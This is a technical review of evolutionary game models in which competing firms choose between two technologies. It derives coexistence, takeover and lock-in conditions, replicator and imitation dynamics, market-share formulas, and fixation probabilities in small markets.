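# Evolutionary game models of competing firms choosing between two technologies: coexistence, lock-in and payoff asymmetry

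## What do these models describe, and what does payoff asymmetry mean?

Evolutionary game models of technology choice are mathematical models of markets in which a firm's profit from a technology depends on which technology other firms use. They come from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s and 1980s to explain how competing behaviours spread through animal populations. Economists then adapted it to firms, whose choices spread by copying and learning rather than breeding. The models track the share of firms using each of two technologies and predict whether both keep a share or one takes the whole market. The technology that takes the market may not be the one that would earn firms the most.

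The smallest case has two firms. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, study two firms that sell into the same product market, each of which must invest in a high-benefit technology (H) or a low-benefit one (L). H earns more for a firm that has it to itself. If both firms invest in H they compete head-on, and each keeps only part of the benefit. Four numbers then describe a firm's position:

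| The firm's choice | Rival chooses H | Rival chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| H | a | b |
| L | c | d |

b is the profit of a firm that has H while its rival has L, and c is the rival's profit. The same table applies to both firms as long as they are alike.

To extend the game from two firms to a market, modellers assume a large population in which firms meet at random and play in pairs. If a share x of the firms uses H, an H-firm earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and an L-firm earns cx + d(1 − x). Szabó and Fáth's long review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, lists the assumptions behind this step: the population is very large, all firms have the same payoffs and the same way of revising their choices, any firm is equally likely to meet any other, firms revise rarely compared with how often they play, and nobody looks ahead. The model also treats a firm's profit as an average over separate two-firm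 contests, which makes profit a linear function of x. This is convenient but probably wrong in detail for most markets, since a real firm usually competes with many others at once.

### Matching, differentiation and dominance

Only two differences in the table affect a firm's best choice. The first, a − c, is the gain from choosing H instead of L when the rival has H. The second, b − d, is the same gain when the rival has L. All such games fall into three classes, depending on the signs of these differences.

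In a matching game, a is greater than c and d is greater than b, so each firm does best by choosing what the others choose. A standard example is VHS versus Betamax video recorders, which Szabó and Fáth cite along with Linux versus Windows. The usual reason to match is that a technology becomes more useful as more people use it. A market is in lock-in when every firm uses the same technology and none would gain by switching alone, even if the other technology would pay all of them more.

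If a is less than c and b is greater than d, the firms are in a differentiation game, where each does best by choosing the technology the others do not choose. *Diversity in Schumpeterian Games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025) gives a market version in which firms either develop a new product or keep making the old one. A lone innovator gets all the customers for the new product. When nearly every firm innovates, it becomes worth serving the customers who still want something only the old product offers.

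If a − c and b − d have the same sign, one technology dominates, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Dominance concerns each firm's own incentive, so H can dominate even when a is smaller than d. Every firm then moves to H and earns less than when all of them used L.

Researchers use "coordination" for both matching and differentiation. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, use it to mean matching. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han use it to mean that the two firms choose different technologies. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, describe the same H-and-L game as a coordination game with asymmetric rewards and, elsewhere, as an "(anti-)coordination problem".

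The double use arises because, with exactly two firms in fixed roles, one can swap the names of the second firm's options so that "H for me, L for you" counts as a match. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) uses this kind of equivalence to cover every two-option game with two strict equilibria (outcomes where either firm would lose by switching on its own) in one payoff form. Swapping names fails in a single population where any firm may meet any other, because no firm is fixed as the second one, and there the two classes behave in opposite ways.

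### How firms revise their choices

Classical game theory assumes that firms are fully rational, know the whole game, and know that the others are rational too. In an evolutionary model, each firm instead reconsiders its technology at random times, following a simple rule based on current profits. The outcome is whatever this rule leads to, which matters most when the game has several equilibria and rationality alone does not determine which one occurs.

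Copying is the least demanding rule. A firm looks at another firm chosen at random and compares profits. In the version that Ogbo, Elgarig and Han use, the probability that it switches to the other firm's technology is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(other firm's profit − own profit))).

This is the Fermi formula, borrowed from physics, and β is the imitation strength. At β = 0, the firm has a 50% chance of copying the other, whatever their profits. If the other firm earns 1 unit more, the chance of copying is 52.5% at β = 0.1 and 73% at β = 1. At β = 1, the firm still has a 27% chance of copying one that earns 1 unit less. Ogbo and her co-authors run their two-firm game at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Imitation is weak at the low end of this range. At 0.01, a profit gap of 4 units raises the chance of copying only to 51%.

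Under best response, a revising firm works out which technology would earn more at the current market shares and adopts it. This takes more knowledge than copying, since the firm must know the shares and the payoff of a technology it may never have used. A best-responding firm can also revive a technology that has died out, which is impossible under pure copying because a copied technology must already have a user. Mohammadi and colleagues add a small fixed probability that the firm picks the wrong option.

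The logit rule is a noisy best response in which expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A revising firm chooses H with probability

P(H) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(profit from H − profit from L)/K)),

where K measures the noise. The curve has the same shape as the Fermi formula with β = 1/K, but a logit firm compares two technologies, used or unused, while a copying firm compares itself with another firm. When nobody has yet adopted H, the gap in favour of L is d − b, and if that gap is positive the chance of choosing H anyway is 1/(1 + e^((d − b)/K)). This starting probability of a mistake is the error rate, η.

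### The replicator equation

From a copying rule one can derive how the whole market moves. Take the variant in which a firm copies only a more profitable firm, with a probability proportional to the gap in profit. Suppose H currently pays more. The chance that a revising firm uses L is 1 − x, and the chance that it happens to look at an H-firm is x, so a fraction x(1 − x) of revisions could bring a switch to H, and each does so in proportion to the gap. If L pays more, the same fraction x(1 − x) of revisions pairs an H-firm with an L-firm, and x falls instead. One equation covers both directions:

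dx/dt = x(1 − x) [(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. The term in square brackets is the profit of H minus the profit of L, and the factor x(1 − x) appears because copying requires users of both technologies.

Under the Fermi formula, firms sometimes switch to the less profitable technology, and the net flow between the two technologies is x(1 − x) times the hyperbolic tangent of half of β times the profit difference. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) notes this tangent form, and *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) points out that it differs from the replicator equation even in an infinite population. With two technologies, the difference affects only the speed of change, because the tangent is positive, zero or negative exactly when the profit difference is. The market therefore moves in the same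 direction and stops at the same points as under the replicator equation.

Those places are the rest points. The market rests at x = 0 and x = 1, since there is nobody different to copy, and it may also rest at a mixture where the two profits are equal:

x* = (b − d) / ((b − d) + (c − a)),

provided this lies between 0 and 1. A rest point is stable if the market returns after a small push and unstable if it drifts further away. At x = 0 a push means that a few firms adopt H; they meet almost only L-firms, so H spreads if b exceeds d. At x = 1 a few firms adopt L, and L spreads if c exceeds a. So the two signs that classify the game also settle which rest points are stable.

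Mohammadi and colleagues use the following matching game, where one may read A as a new technology and B as an old one:

| | Other uses A | Other uses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

Here a − c = 1 and b − d = −2, so the profits are equal at x* = 2/3. With half the firms on A, A earns 2 and B earns 2.5, so A declines. With 80% on A, A earns 3.2 and B earns 2.8, so A spreads. The mixture at 2/3 is therefore unstable, and 2/3 is the tipping share, x°, above which A takes over and below which it dies out. Both uniform markets are stable.

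With the following illustrative numbers, the innovation model of Falniowski and Pliś is a differentiation game. The market is worth 4 with the old product. The new product adds 4, features that only the old product has are worth 2 to customers, and innovating costs a firm 2. If both firms innovate, they split 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 and each pay the cost, which leaves each with 1. If only one innovates, it earns 6 − 2 = 4 and its rival earns the 2 from the old product's unique features. If both stay with the old product, they get 2 each.

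| | Other innovates | Other keeps the old product |
|---|---|---|
| Innovate | 1 | 4 |
| Keep the old product | 2 | 2 |

Now a − c = −1 and b − d = 2, so the signs are reversed from the matching game, and the two choices again earn equal profits when 2/3 of firms innovate. When half the firms innovate, innovation earns 2.5 and the alternative earns 2, so innovation spreads. When 80% innovate, innovation earns only 1.6 against 2, so its share falls. The mixture is therefore stable and both uniform markets are unstable, which means the two choices coexist wherever the market starts, as long as both are present. Falniowski and Pliś state this result for a family of revision rules in which firms move only towards the more profitable choice.

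Cut the cost of innovating from 2 to 0.5 and the same market falls into the dominance class:

| | Other innovates | Other keeps the old product |
|---|---|---|
| Innovate | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Keep the old product | 2 | 2 |

Innovation is more profitable at every x, so x = 1 is the only stable rest point. With these numbers, the two products coexist when the cost is between 1 and 4, and the share of innovators is (4 − cost)/3. No firm innovates when the cost is above 4.

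Coexistence in a population need not make firms better off. At the stable mixture in the cost-2 market, every firm earns 2 on average, the same as if no firm had innovated. The average is this low because randomly paired firms make different choices in only 4/9 of meetings; in the rest, both innovate or both sell the old product. A pair that always chose differently would earn 4 and 2, an average of 3.

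Noise in the logit rule can also move the rest points. In the matching game above, with K = 0.25, the stable rest points are at almost no A-firms and at about 98% A-firms, and the tipping share rises from 0.67 to about 0.77. With K = 1, the high-A rest point disappears, and the only one left has about 20% of firms using A. Noisy copying with the Fermi formula never moves the rest points in a large population, for the reason already given.

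In the matching game, each firm earns 4 if all firms use A and 2 if all use B, so A is payoff-dominant. But B is risk-dominant, meaning that it has the higher expected payoff against a rival equally likely to choose either technology (2.5, compared with 2 for A). In general, the first technology is risk-dominant if a + b > c + d. This is equivalent to its tipping share being below one half in a matching game, and to its holding more than half of the stable mixture in a differentiation game. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han instead call a technology risk-dominant if it is more likely than the other to reach fixation, which means spreading from a single firm to a whole finite population. For large populations and two-firm games, their condition reduces to the same inequality.

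### Three kinds of payoff asymmetry

Researchers apply "asymmetric" to several inequalities in payoffs, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

Asymmetry between technologies means that one technology has a higher payoff than the other, as when a exceeds d in a matching game or when H has the larger benefit in the adoption game. All firms agree on which technology is better. The models are used to find whether all, some or none of the firms end up using it.

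An agreed outcome is asymmetric between the two firms when b differs from c. In the cost-2 innovation market, two firms that agree to choose differently earn 4 and 2, and each would prefer the 4. They must settle which firm accepts the 2 and how much the other pays it. A transfer of 1 would give both firms 3. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han build their model of prior agreements around such compensation because, they argue, no firm would otherwise commit to L. Matching games can have the same problem when both firms want a common standard but each prefers its own. Game theorists call this kind of game the battle of the sexes, and *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* studies such games.

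Asymmetry between kinds of firm means that firms face different payoff tables. A large firm might pay less to install H than a small one. This raises the question of which kind of firm ends up with the better technology. In *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) separate differences that come from a player's surroundings from differences in the players themselves. They also show that in the limit of weak selection, where payoffs barely influence who copies whom, a mixture of unequal interactions behaves like a single symmetric game. A model with identical firms may therefore be a fair approximation of an unequal market if β is very small, but this result does not justify using one when firms respond strongly to profit.

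Firms can also differ in other ways when their payoff tables are the same, and this can matter just as much. If incumbents and entrants each meet only firms from the other group, Szabó and Fáth's analysis implies that the stable mixture of a differentiation game becomes a saddle, a rest point that attracts from some directions and repels in others. One group then moves entirely to H and the other entirely to L, despite their identical tables. In Mohammadi and colleagues' matching game, different attitudes to risk produce a lasting split. The 30% of the population who like risk stay on A, while the cautious 70% stay on B. The average payoff is 1.97, slightly less than if everyone had settled on B.

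### Notation

Different papers use the same letters for different things, sometimes even in a familiar-looking formula. From here on, the letters have the meanings in the middle column.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other uses in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| α | Market-sharing factor: the fraction of the full benefit each firm keeps when both choose the same technology | Value that an innovation adds to the market (Falniowski and Pliś) |
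| β | Imitation strength | Attitude to risk (Mohammadi and colleagues); value left to a firm that does not innovate (Falniowski and Pliś) |
| ε | Arrangement cost: the price of setting up a prior agreement | Probability of a mistake (Mohammadi and colleagues; Szabó and Fáth) |
| η | Error rate at the start, when nobody has adopted the new technology | |
| r | Benefit ratio: the benefit of H divided by the benefit of L | Share at which two strategies pay the same (Szabó and Fáth) |
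| g | Payoff gain: how much more the new technology pays than the old one when everyone uses it, as a fraction of the old payoff | |
| x° | Tipping share in a matching game | |

Ogbo, Elgarig and Han call the market-sharing factor, α, the competitive level of the market, but a lower α means fiercer competition, because firms that choose the same technology each keep a smaller share. In the 2025 version of the model, the label includes the word "reversed".

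## When do rival firms split between two technologies, and when does the better one take over?

In the adoption game of Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, a firm's profit is the benefit of its technology minus the cost of investing in it. H has benefit b_H and cost c_H, while L has benefit b_L and cost c_L. Two firms with the same technology each keep only the fraction α of its benefit. Without any agreement between the firms, the payoffs are:

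| | Rival chooses H | Rival chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| H | a = αb_H − c_H | b = b_H − c_H |
| L | c = b_L − c_L | d = αb_L − c_L |

The market-sharing factor α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, two firms with the same technology split its benefit evenly. Below 0.5, their combined benefit is less than a single firm would earn, as in a price war. Above 0.5, it is more, perhaps because they serve partly different customers. Each firm pays the full cost whatever the value of α.

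Ogbo, Elgarig and Han also assume that b_H is at least b_L and that b is greater than c, so a firm with H to itself earns more than a firm with L to itself. They present the second assumption as being without loss of generality, but it excludes markets where H has the larger benefit and costs so much that a firm would earn more with L to itself.

### Why L never takes over

Under these assumptions, b exceeds c, and c exceeds d because α is below 1. So b exceeds d, which means a firm whose rival uses L does better with H. L therefore cannot dominate, and the game cannot be a matching game, since either would require d to exceed b. This means firms never become locked in to L.

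What remains open is the best reply to a rival that uses H. L pays c and H pays a. If c is greater than a, the firms are in a differentiation game and both technologies persist. If a is greater than c, H dominates and takes the whole market. The change happens at

α = (b_L + c_H − c_L) / b_H,

which is 1/r when the two technologies cost the same. If rivals simply divide the benefit evenly, H has to be more than twice as good as L to drive it out.

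When H takes over, firms are never worse off than if they all used L, because a > c > d whenever H dominates. This is not guaranteed in the innovation model discussed below.

The assumption that b exceeds c matters here. With b_H = 3, b_L = 2, c_L = 1 and α = 0.8, if H cost more than 2.4, d would exceed b and L would take over.

### The share of firms using H

When both technologies persist, the market settles at the stable mixture of the replicator equation, (b − d)/((b − d) + (c − a)). With the adoption payoffs put in, the costs cancel from the denominator:

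share of H = (b_H − αb_L − (c_H − c_L)) / ((1 − α)(b_H + b_L)).

With equal costs, only the benefit ratio and the market-sharing factor matter:

share of H = (r − α) / ((1 − α)(1 + r)).

These two formulas follow by substitution from the payoffs of Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, who study finite populations and do not use the formulas themselves. At r = 1 the technologies are equally good, and half the firms use each. The share of H rises quickly as r increases. At α = 0.5, two thirds of the firms use H when it is 25% better than L, 80% when it is 50% better, and all of them when it is twice as good.

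Milder competition (higher α) also favours H. With r = 1.5, H's share is about 60% when α is close to 0, 80% at α = 0.5, and 100% from α = 2/3 upwards. When α is close to 0, firms with the same technology ruin each other, and the technologies' shares are proportional to their benefits. As α rises, meeting a rival with the same technology hurts less, so firms have less reason to settle for L.

H's market share falls linearly as its cost rises. With b_H = 3, b_L = 2, c_L = 1 and α = 0.5, it falls by 40 percentage points for each extra unit of c_H, from 80% when H costs 1 to 60% at 1.5 and 44% at 1.9. At a cost of 1.9, most firms use L even though H is still the more profitable technology to have alone (1.1 against 1). This is because sharing halves the benefit, which takes 1.5 from an H-firm but only 1 from an L-firm.

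### Two markets at α = 0.5

Ogbo, Elgarig and Han run their simulations with two sets of numbers. Both technologies cost 1 and b_L is 2 in each, while b_H is either 3 or 6. At α = 0.5 the payoffs are:

| | a | b | c | d | Best reply to H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b_H = 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | L | 80% of firms use H |
| b_H = 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | H | All firms use H |

In the b_H = 3 market, H-firms and L-firms earn the same when 80% of firms use H. An H-firm earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, and an L-firm earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. In the b_H = 6 market, H-firms earn more than L-firms whatever share of firms use H.

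So at α = 0.5 the two markets belong to different classes, although the papers describe both as coordination problems. Ogbo, Song and Han use the same two sets of numbers, mostly at α = 0.5, and write that baseline incentives for coordination are inherently strong when b_H = 6. If coordination means choosing different technologies, the payoffs imply the opposite, because a firm facing an H rival loses 1 by choosing L when b_H = 6 and gains 0.5 when b_H = 3. It seems better to read comparisons between these two games as comparing a market where H dominates with one where firms already want to differ.

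### When a split would pay more but firms do not choose it

Two firms earn b + c between them if they choose different technologies and 2a if they both choose H, so the split is better for the pair when b + c exceeds 2a. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, in their analysis of agreements, require b + c to exceed twice the larger of a and d, but b + c always exceeds 2d because b and c are both larger than d.

Written in terms of α, the split stays jointly better up to a value exactly halfway between the takeover point and 1. This is true whatever the costs. There is therefore always a window in which H has taken over although a split would earn the two firms more in total:

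| | H takes over above | Split jointly better below |
|---|---|---|
| b_H = 3 | α = 2/3 | α = 5/6 |
| b_H = 6 | α = 1/3 | α = 2/3 |

The b_H = 6 market at α = 0.5 is in the middle of its window. Two H-firms earn 2 each. If one moved to L, the H-firm would earn 5 and the L-firm 1, raising the total from 4 to 6. Neither firm moves, because its own earnings would fall from 2 to 1. Both firms do better under the split than under all-H only if the H-firm pays the L-firm more than 1 and less than 3. A payment of 2 leaves both with 3. At α = 0.6 the payment must be between 1.6 and 2.4, and at α = 2/3 no payment leaves both firms better off.

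This game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that the firms would not both gain by giving up the dominant choice, because two L-firms would earn even less than two H-firms. There is a gain only when the firms use different technologies, and without a payment between them, all of it goes to one firm.

Below the takeover point, both firms earn more in a split than at the mixed equilibrium, even without any payment. *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (2020) gives the general result that the average payoff at the mixed equilibrium is lower than the smaller of the two payoffs in a split. In the adoption game, an L-firm at equilibrium earns c when it meets an H-firm and only d when it meets another L-firm, so its average is below c, and H-firms earn the same average. With b_H = 3 and α = 0.5, every firm averages 0.8 at equilibrium, while the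 two firms in a split would earn 2 and 1.

Ogbo, Elgarig and Han argue that no firm would commit to L without compensation. This is correct inside the window, but the argument is weaker below it, because a firm that is sure its rival will use H prefers L anyway. The firms would still disagree about who gets H, and compensation is one way to settle that. The models of prior agreements describe how such deals work.

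### What random meetings cost

How much of the loss comes from too many firms using H, and how much from firms meeting at random? One can separate the two by imagining a planner who sets the share of H but has no say over who meets whom. If the share is x, the average payoff across the market is

ax² + (b + c)x(1 − x) + d(1 − x)²,

and in the adoption game it is highest at

x = (b + c − 2d) / (2(b + c − a − d)),

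or at x = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table compares this best random mix with the equilibrium and with an arranged split, in which every pair consists of one H-firm and one L-firm. The figures are direct calculations from the payoff table, and the papers do not report them.

| b_H | α | H share at equilibrium | Average payoff at equilibrium | H share in best random mix | Average payoff in best random mix | Average payoff in arranged split |
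|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 65% | 0.44 | 53% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 100% | 1.10 | 73% | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 100% | 1.70 | 100% | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 88% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.43 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 100% | 2.00 | 75% | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 100% | 3.20 | 100% | 3.20 | 3.00 |

The equilibrium has too many H-firms in every row where the best mix contains any L-firms. A firm that switches from L to H considers its own gain but ignores the profit it takes from the H-firms it will meet. The switch also helps the L-firms it meets, because it no longer competes with them, but their total gain is smaller than the H-firms' loss. At the equilibrium, L-firms are the minority, and each has less to gain than an H-firm has to lose.

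Correcting the share raises the average payoff only slightly, though. With b_H = 3 and α = 0.5, moving from 80% to 60% H raises it from 0.80 to 0.90, while an arranged split raises it to 1.50. Two firms that meet at random use different technologies 32% of the time at 80% H and 48% of the time at 60% H, and this can't exceed 50% at any share. A tax on H or a quota for L would change the share but not who meets whom, so in this model it could capture only the smaller part of the gain.

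The best random mix becomes all-H at exactly the α where the arranged split stops being jointly better. So inside the window, even an unarranged market would earn more on average with some L-firms than with none. In the b_H = 6 market at α = 0.5, the best mix has 25% of firms on L. Those firms would average 0.75 and the H-firms 2.75, so the L-firms would switch to H.

The split column does not change with α, since firms that use different technologies never share a benefit. The two-firm set-up makes the split look better than it would with more firms, because a firm with ten rivals cannot be different from all of them.

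### Which revision rules lead to the mixture

The equilibrium share is a useful prediction only if firms reach it. Falniowski and Pliś prove that they do under any rule that moves them only towards the more profitable technology, as long as both are in use at the start. One such rule is proportional imitation, the copying rule behind the replicator equation, and Falniowski and Pliś name two others. Under the Smith rule, a firm compares the profits of the two technologies directly, whether or not anyone uses the other one, and switches at a rate proportional to the difference. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, it compares the other technology's profit with the market average.

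The proof is that such a rule always moves the share of H towards the equilibrium, and the share cannot overshoot it because it is a single quantity that changes continuously.

The rules differ in speed. Suppose 10% of firms use H in the b_H = 3 market at α = 0.5, so H earns 1.75 more than L. If all three rules have the same constant of proportionality, the share of H grows ten times as fast under the Smith rule as under imitation, and nine times as fast under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule. Imitation is slower because a firm has to come across one of the few H-firms before it can switch. Unlike imitation, the other two rules also bring H into a market that has no H-firms.

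The theorem does not cover the logit rule, because logit firms sometimes choose the less profitable technology. In the same market, the logit rule also leads to a single stable mixture, but one closer to half and half, with 71% of firms on H at noise K = 0.25 and 61% at K = 1. It also keeps L in use where H dominates. In the b_H = 6 market at α = 0.5 with K = 1, about 16% of firms are on L at any time, purely by mistake. An observer who saw both in use could easily take this for a differentiation game. Chance can also remove a technology from a small population of firms even where a large population would keep both.

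A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes firms revise one by one in continuous time. If many revise at once, they can overshoot the equilibrium. Suppose that every year a quarter of the firms in the b_H = 3 market at α = 0.5 switch to whichever technology paid more at last year's shares. The share of H ends up repeating a four-year cycle of roughly 63%, 73%, 79% and 85% instead of settling at 80%.

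The shares can also move chaotically instead of cycling. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, prove that for every differentiation game there is some revision rule and some period length for which the mixture repels nearby states and the shares move chaotically. Here, chaos means that within a certain set of starting shares, any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. They acknowledge that this set may be so small that nobody would observe the chaos, and that the rules in their main proof may be artificial, since the rate of switching need not rise with the gap in profit. But they also get chaos from a small modification of proportional imitation, in which firms react more strongly to the gap in one direction than in the other. If the equilibrium is half and half, every imitation rule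 that treats the two technologies symmetrically produces chaos once the period is long enough. The adoption game with equal costs has this equilibrium when the two technologies are equally good.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, had already studied a class of congestion games, in which the payoff from a choice falls as more players make it. They found that proportional imitation with long periods can be stable, unstable or chaotic in these games, depending on where the equilibrium lies. A biological model that leads to the same replicator equation in continuous time converged for every parameter value.

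This probably matters little to someone who uses the formula for the share of H if investment is slow and firms decide at different times. Overshooting also requires fairly fast revision, with several comparisons per period or a sharper reaction to the payoff gap. If each firm looks at only one other firm per period and copies it with a probability proportional to that gap, the equation that Bielawski and colleagues use implies that the share approaches the mixture without crossing it. Overshooting is more plausible in an industry where firms decide at the same time, for example because a new generation of equipment has just gone on sale.

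### What the innovation model adds

The adoption game takes the benefits of H and L as given. Falniowski and Pliś's innovation model, the earlier worked example of a differentiation game, derives them from what customers value in each product. Treating innovation this way goes back to a conference paper by Andersen, *Bridging the gap between Schumpeterian competition and evolutionary game theory* (2007). It adapted the Hawk–Dove game, in which animals either fight over a resource or give way, and showed that several strategies, such as innovating and imitating, can coexist. "Schumpeterian" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new products destroying old ones.

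In the version by Falniowski and Pliś, consumers attach a weight to each attribute of a product. The attributes that only the new product has add a value N to the market, and those that only the old product has are worth U. For a touchscreen phone, N would cover the screen and U the physical keyboard that some customers still want. The model assumes that N is greater than U. If V is the value of the market with the old product alone and C the cost of innovating, the stable share of innovators is

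(V + 2(N − U − C)) / (N + U),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Firms that make the same choice always divide the market evenly, which corresponds to α = 0.5 in the adoption game.

Falniowski and Pliś show that the share of innovators rises with N and falls with U. They conclude that the more an innovation adds to the variety on offer, the more firms adopt it. U can determine whether the old product survives. With V = 4, N = 4 and C = 3, one third of firms adopt an innovation that drops old features worth 2 (U = 2). If it kept all the old features, U would be 0 and every firm would innovate. In this model, an old product persists because the new one doesn't replace all of its features, or because innovating is expensive.

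In the innovation model, a rival's innovation can harm a firm that keeps the old product. The adoption game excludes this kind of harm, because an L-firm always gains when its rival moves to H and leaves it with L to itself. A firm that keeps the old product earns V/2 against a similar rival and U against an innovator, so it loses from the rival's innovation whenever U is less than V/2. The example with U = 0 is a prisoner's dilemma in which all firms innovate and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each if none had.

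One might question using U for both what the market loses when every firm innovates and what a firm with the old product earns when competing with an innovator. A firm with loyal customers could earn more than the value of its product's unique features, and the old product would then survive more easily than the formula implies.

Falniowski and Pliś also give firms a third option, to be a "retaliator" that innovates if its rival innovates and otherwise keeps the old product. With V = 8, N = 4, U = 2 and C = 4, the two-choice game settles at two thirds innovators. That mixture remains stable when a few retaliators appear, but from some starting points imitation now leads to a market of retaliators and ordinary non-innovators in which nobody innovates.

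This follows from the payoffs. An innovator earns 6 against a firm that keeps the old product but only 1 against a retaliator, while two firms that both keep the old product earn 4 each. If retaliators also leave each other alone, every firm in a market without innovators earns 4, and innovating earns less than that once retaliators make up more than 40% of the market. The average in the mixture with innovators is 2.67. However, a retaliator must see its rival's choice before making its own, which is difficult when development takes years.

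## How does chance change the outcome when firms are few?

The large-population equation assumes that chance effects average out. In a market of 100 firms, or of ten, several firms in a row may copy less profitable rivals, and eventually the last user of a technology may give it up. If firms only copy each other, none can then bring it back. A finite market of such firms therefore always ends with a single technology, even in a differentiation game, where the equation predicts that both survive indefinitely. How much this matters depends on how long the market takes to lose a technology and how often firms adopt one without copying a rival.

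### One revision at a time

Let Z be the number of firms and k the number that use H. A firm does not compete with itself, so the average profits are

H-firm: ((k − 1)a + (Z − k)b) / (Z − 1)

L-firm: (kc + (Z − k − 1)d) / (Z − 1).

Call the first minus the second Δ(k). At each step one randomly chosen firm revises by the Fermi copying rule. The market gains an H-firm only if the revising firm uses L, the firm it looks at uses H, and it decides to copy. The probabilities of gaining and losing one H-firm are

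gain: (k/Z) × ((Z − k)/Z) / (1 + e^(−βΔ(k)))

loss: (k/Z) × ((Z − k)/Z) / (1 + e^(βΔ(k))).

In the b_H = 3 market with 100 firms and α = 0.5 (so a = 0.5, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 0), Δ(k) = (199.5 − 2.5k)/99. This changes sign at about 80 H-firms, as the large-population equation predicts. When the imitation strength β is 0.1 and there are 50 H-firms, the number of H-firms rises by one with probability 13.0% and falls by one with probability 12.0%. At 90 H-firms, these probabilities are 4.44% and 4.56%. The market therefore tends towards 80 H-firms, but only very weakly at this imitation strength.

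### The chance that a newcomer takes over

The fixation probability of H is the chance that a single H-firm in a market of L-firms eventually converts all the others to H. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco gave the first closed formula for this probability under Fermi copying. The derivation takes a few lines.

Let φ(k) be the probability that H eventually takes over when k firms use it, so φ(0) = 0 and φ(Z) = 1. The market moves by one firm at a time, and φ(k) must equal the average of φ after the next step. This gives

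φ(k + 1) − φ(k) = e^(−βΔ(k)) × (φ(k) − φ(k − 1)),

because the loss probability divided by the gain probability is e^(−βΔ(k)). Each increment of φ is therefore the previous one multiplied by a known factor, and all the increments add up to 1. The first increment is the fixation probability of a lone H-firm:

ρ_H = 1 / (1 + the sum over i from 1 to Z − 1 of e^(−β(Δ(1) + … + Δ(i)))).

The last increment, 1 − φ(Z − 1), is the chance that a lone L-firm takes over a market of H-firms, ρ_L. It equals the first increment times all the factors in between, so the ratio of the two is simple even though each of them is not:

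ρ_H / ρ_L = e^(β(Δ(1) + … + Δ(Z − 1))) = e^(β((a + b − c − d)Z/2 − a + d)).

H has the higher fixation probability when the exponent is positive, which means when

a(Z − 2) + bZ > cZ + d(Z − 2).

For large Z this condition becomes a + b > c + d, the condition for risk dominance. In a small market the exact condition can give a different result. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) gives the example of a differentiation game with a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1, where the first option is more common on average with 19 or more players and less common with 17 or fewer. This reversal cannot occur in the adoption game if the technologies cost the same and H has the larger benefit, because H then satisfies the exact condition for any number of firms.

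In the example, the summed profit differences total 74.5. At β = 0.1, a lone H-firm takes over with a probability of about 0.17 and a lone L-firm with a probability of about 0.0001, a ratio of 1,720. If firms ignored profits, a lone firm of either type would take over with a probability of 0.01. L rarely takes over, even though a lone L-firm among H-firms earns nearly 0.5 more than its rivals, because that advantage lasts only until about 20 firms use L. To convert the other 80, L would have to keep spreading while it was less profitable.

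### The rare-mutation method

Modellers add mutation to describe how a finite market behaves in the long run. With a small probability μ, a revising firm switches technology without copying another firm. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) compares four revision processes and finds that the Fermi rule needs mutation to have a well-defined long-run share, while rules based only on a player's own payoffs do not.

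When mutations are very rare, each newcomer either dies out or takes over before the next arrives, and the market is almost always uniform. The model then reduces to jumps between all-H and all-L, an approximation that Fudenberg and Imhof put on a firm footing in 2006. All-L turns into all-H at the rate μρ_H and the reverse happens at μρ_L, so μ cancels, and the market spends the fraction

ρ_H / (ρ_H + ρ_L)

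of its time with every firm on H. With more than two strategies the same calculation gives a stationary distribution over all the uniform populations.

For the example, this fraction is 68% at β = 0.01, 99.94% at β = 0.1, and indistinguishable from 100% at β = 1. The large-population equation predicts that both technologies are in use, with 80% of firms using H. So the same payoffs and copying rule produce either a market where a fifth of firms use L or one where almost none do.

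The shortcut also exaggerates a modest lead. When the cost of H rises from 1 to 1.9, the large-population share of H is 44%, but at β = 1 the market is all-H less than a millionth of the time under the shortcut. The two methods can also give the same average share for very different markets. With two equally good technologies, each with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, both methods give an average share of 50%. Under the shortcut, however, the market is all-H half the time and all-L the other half, and every firm earns 0, while firms in the large-population mixture earn 0.5 on average.

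### How firmly the market holds the mixture

Which picture is better depends on how hard it is to leave the mixture. To lose L, the market must go from 80 H-firms to 100 against the pull of profit. Adding up H's disadvantage over those steps and multiplying by β gives a barrier, which for large Z is approximately

βZ(c − a)² / (2(b − d + c − a)).

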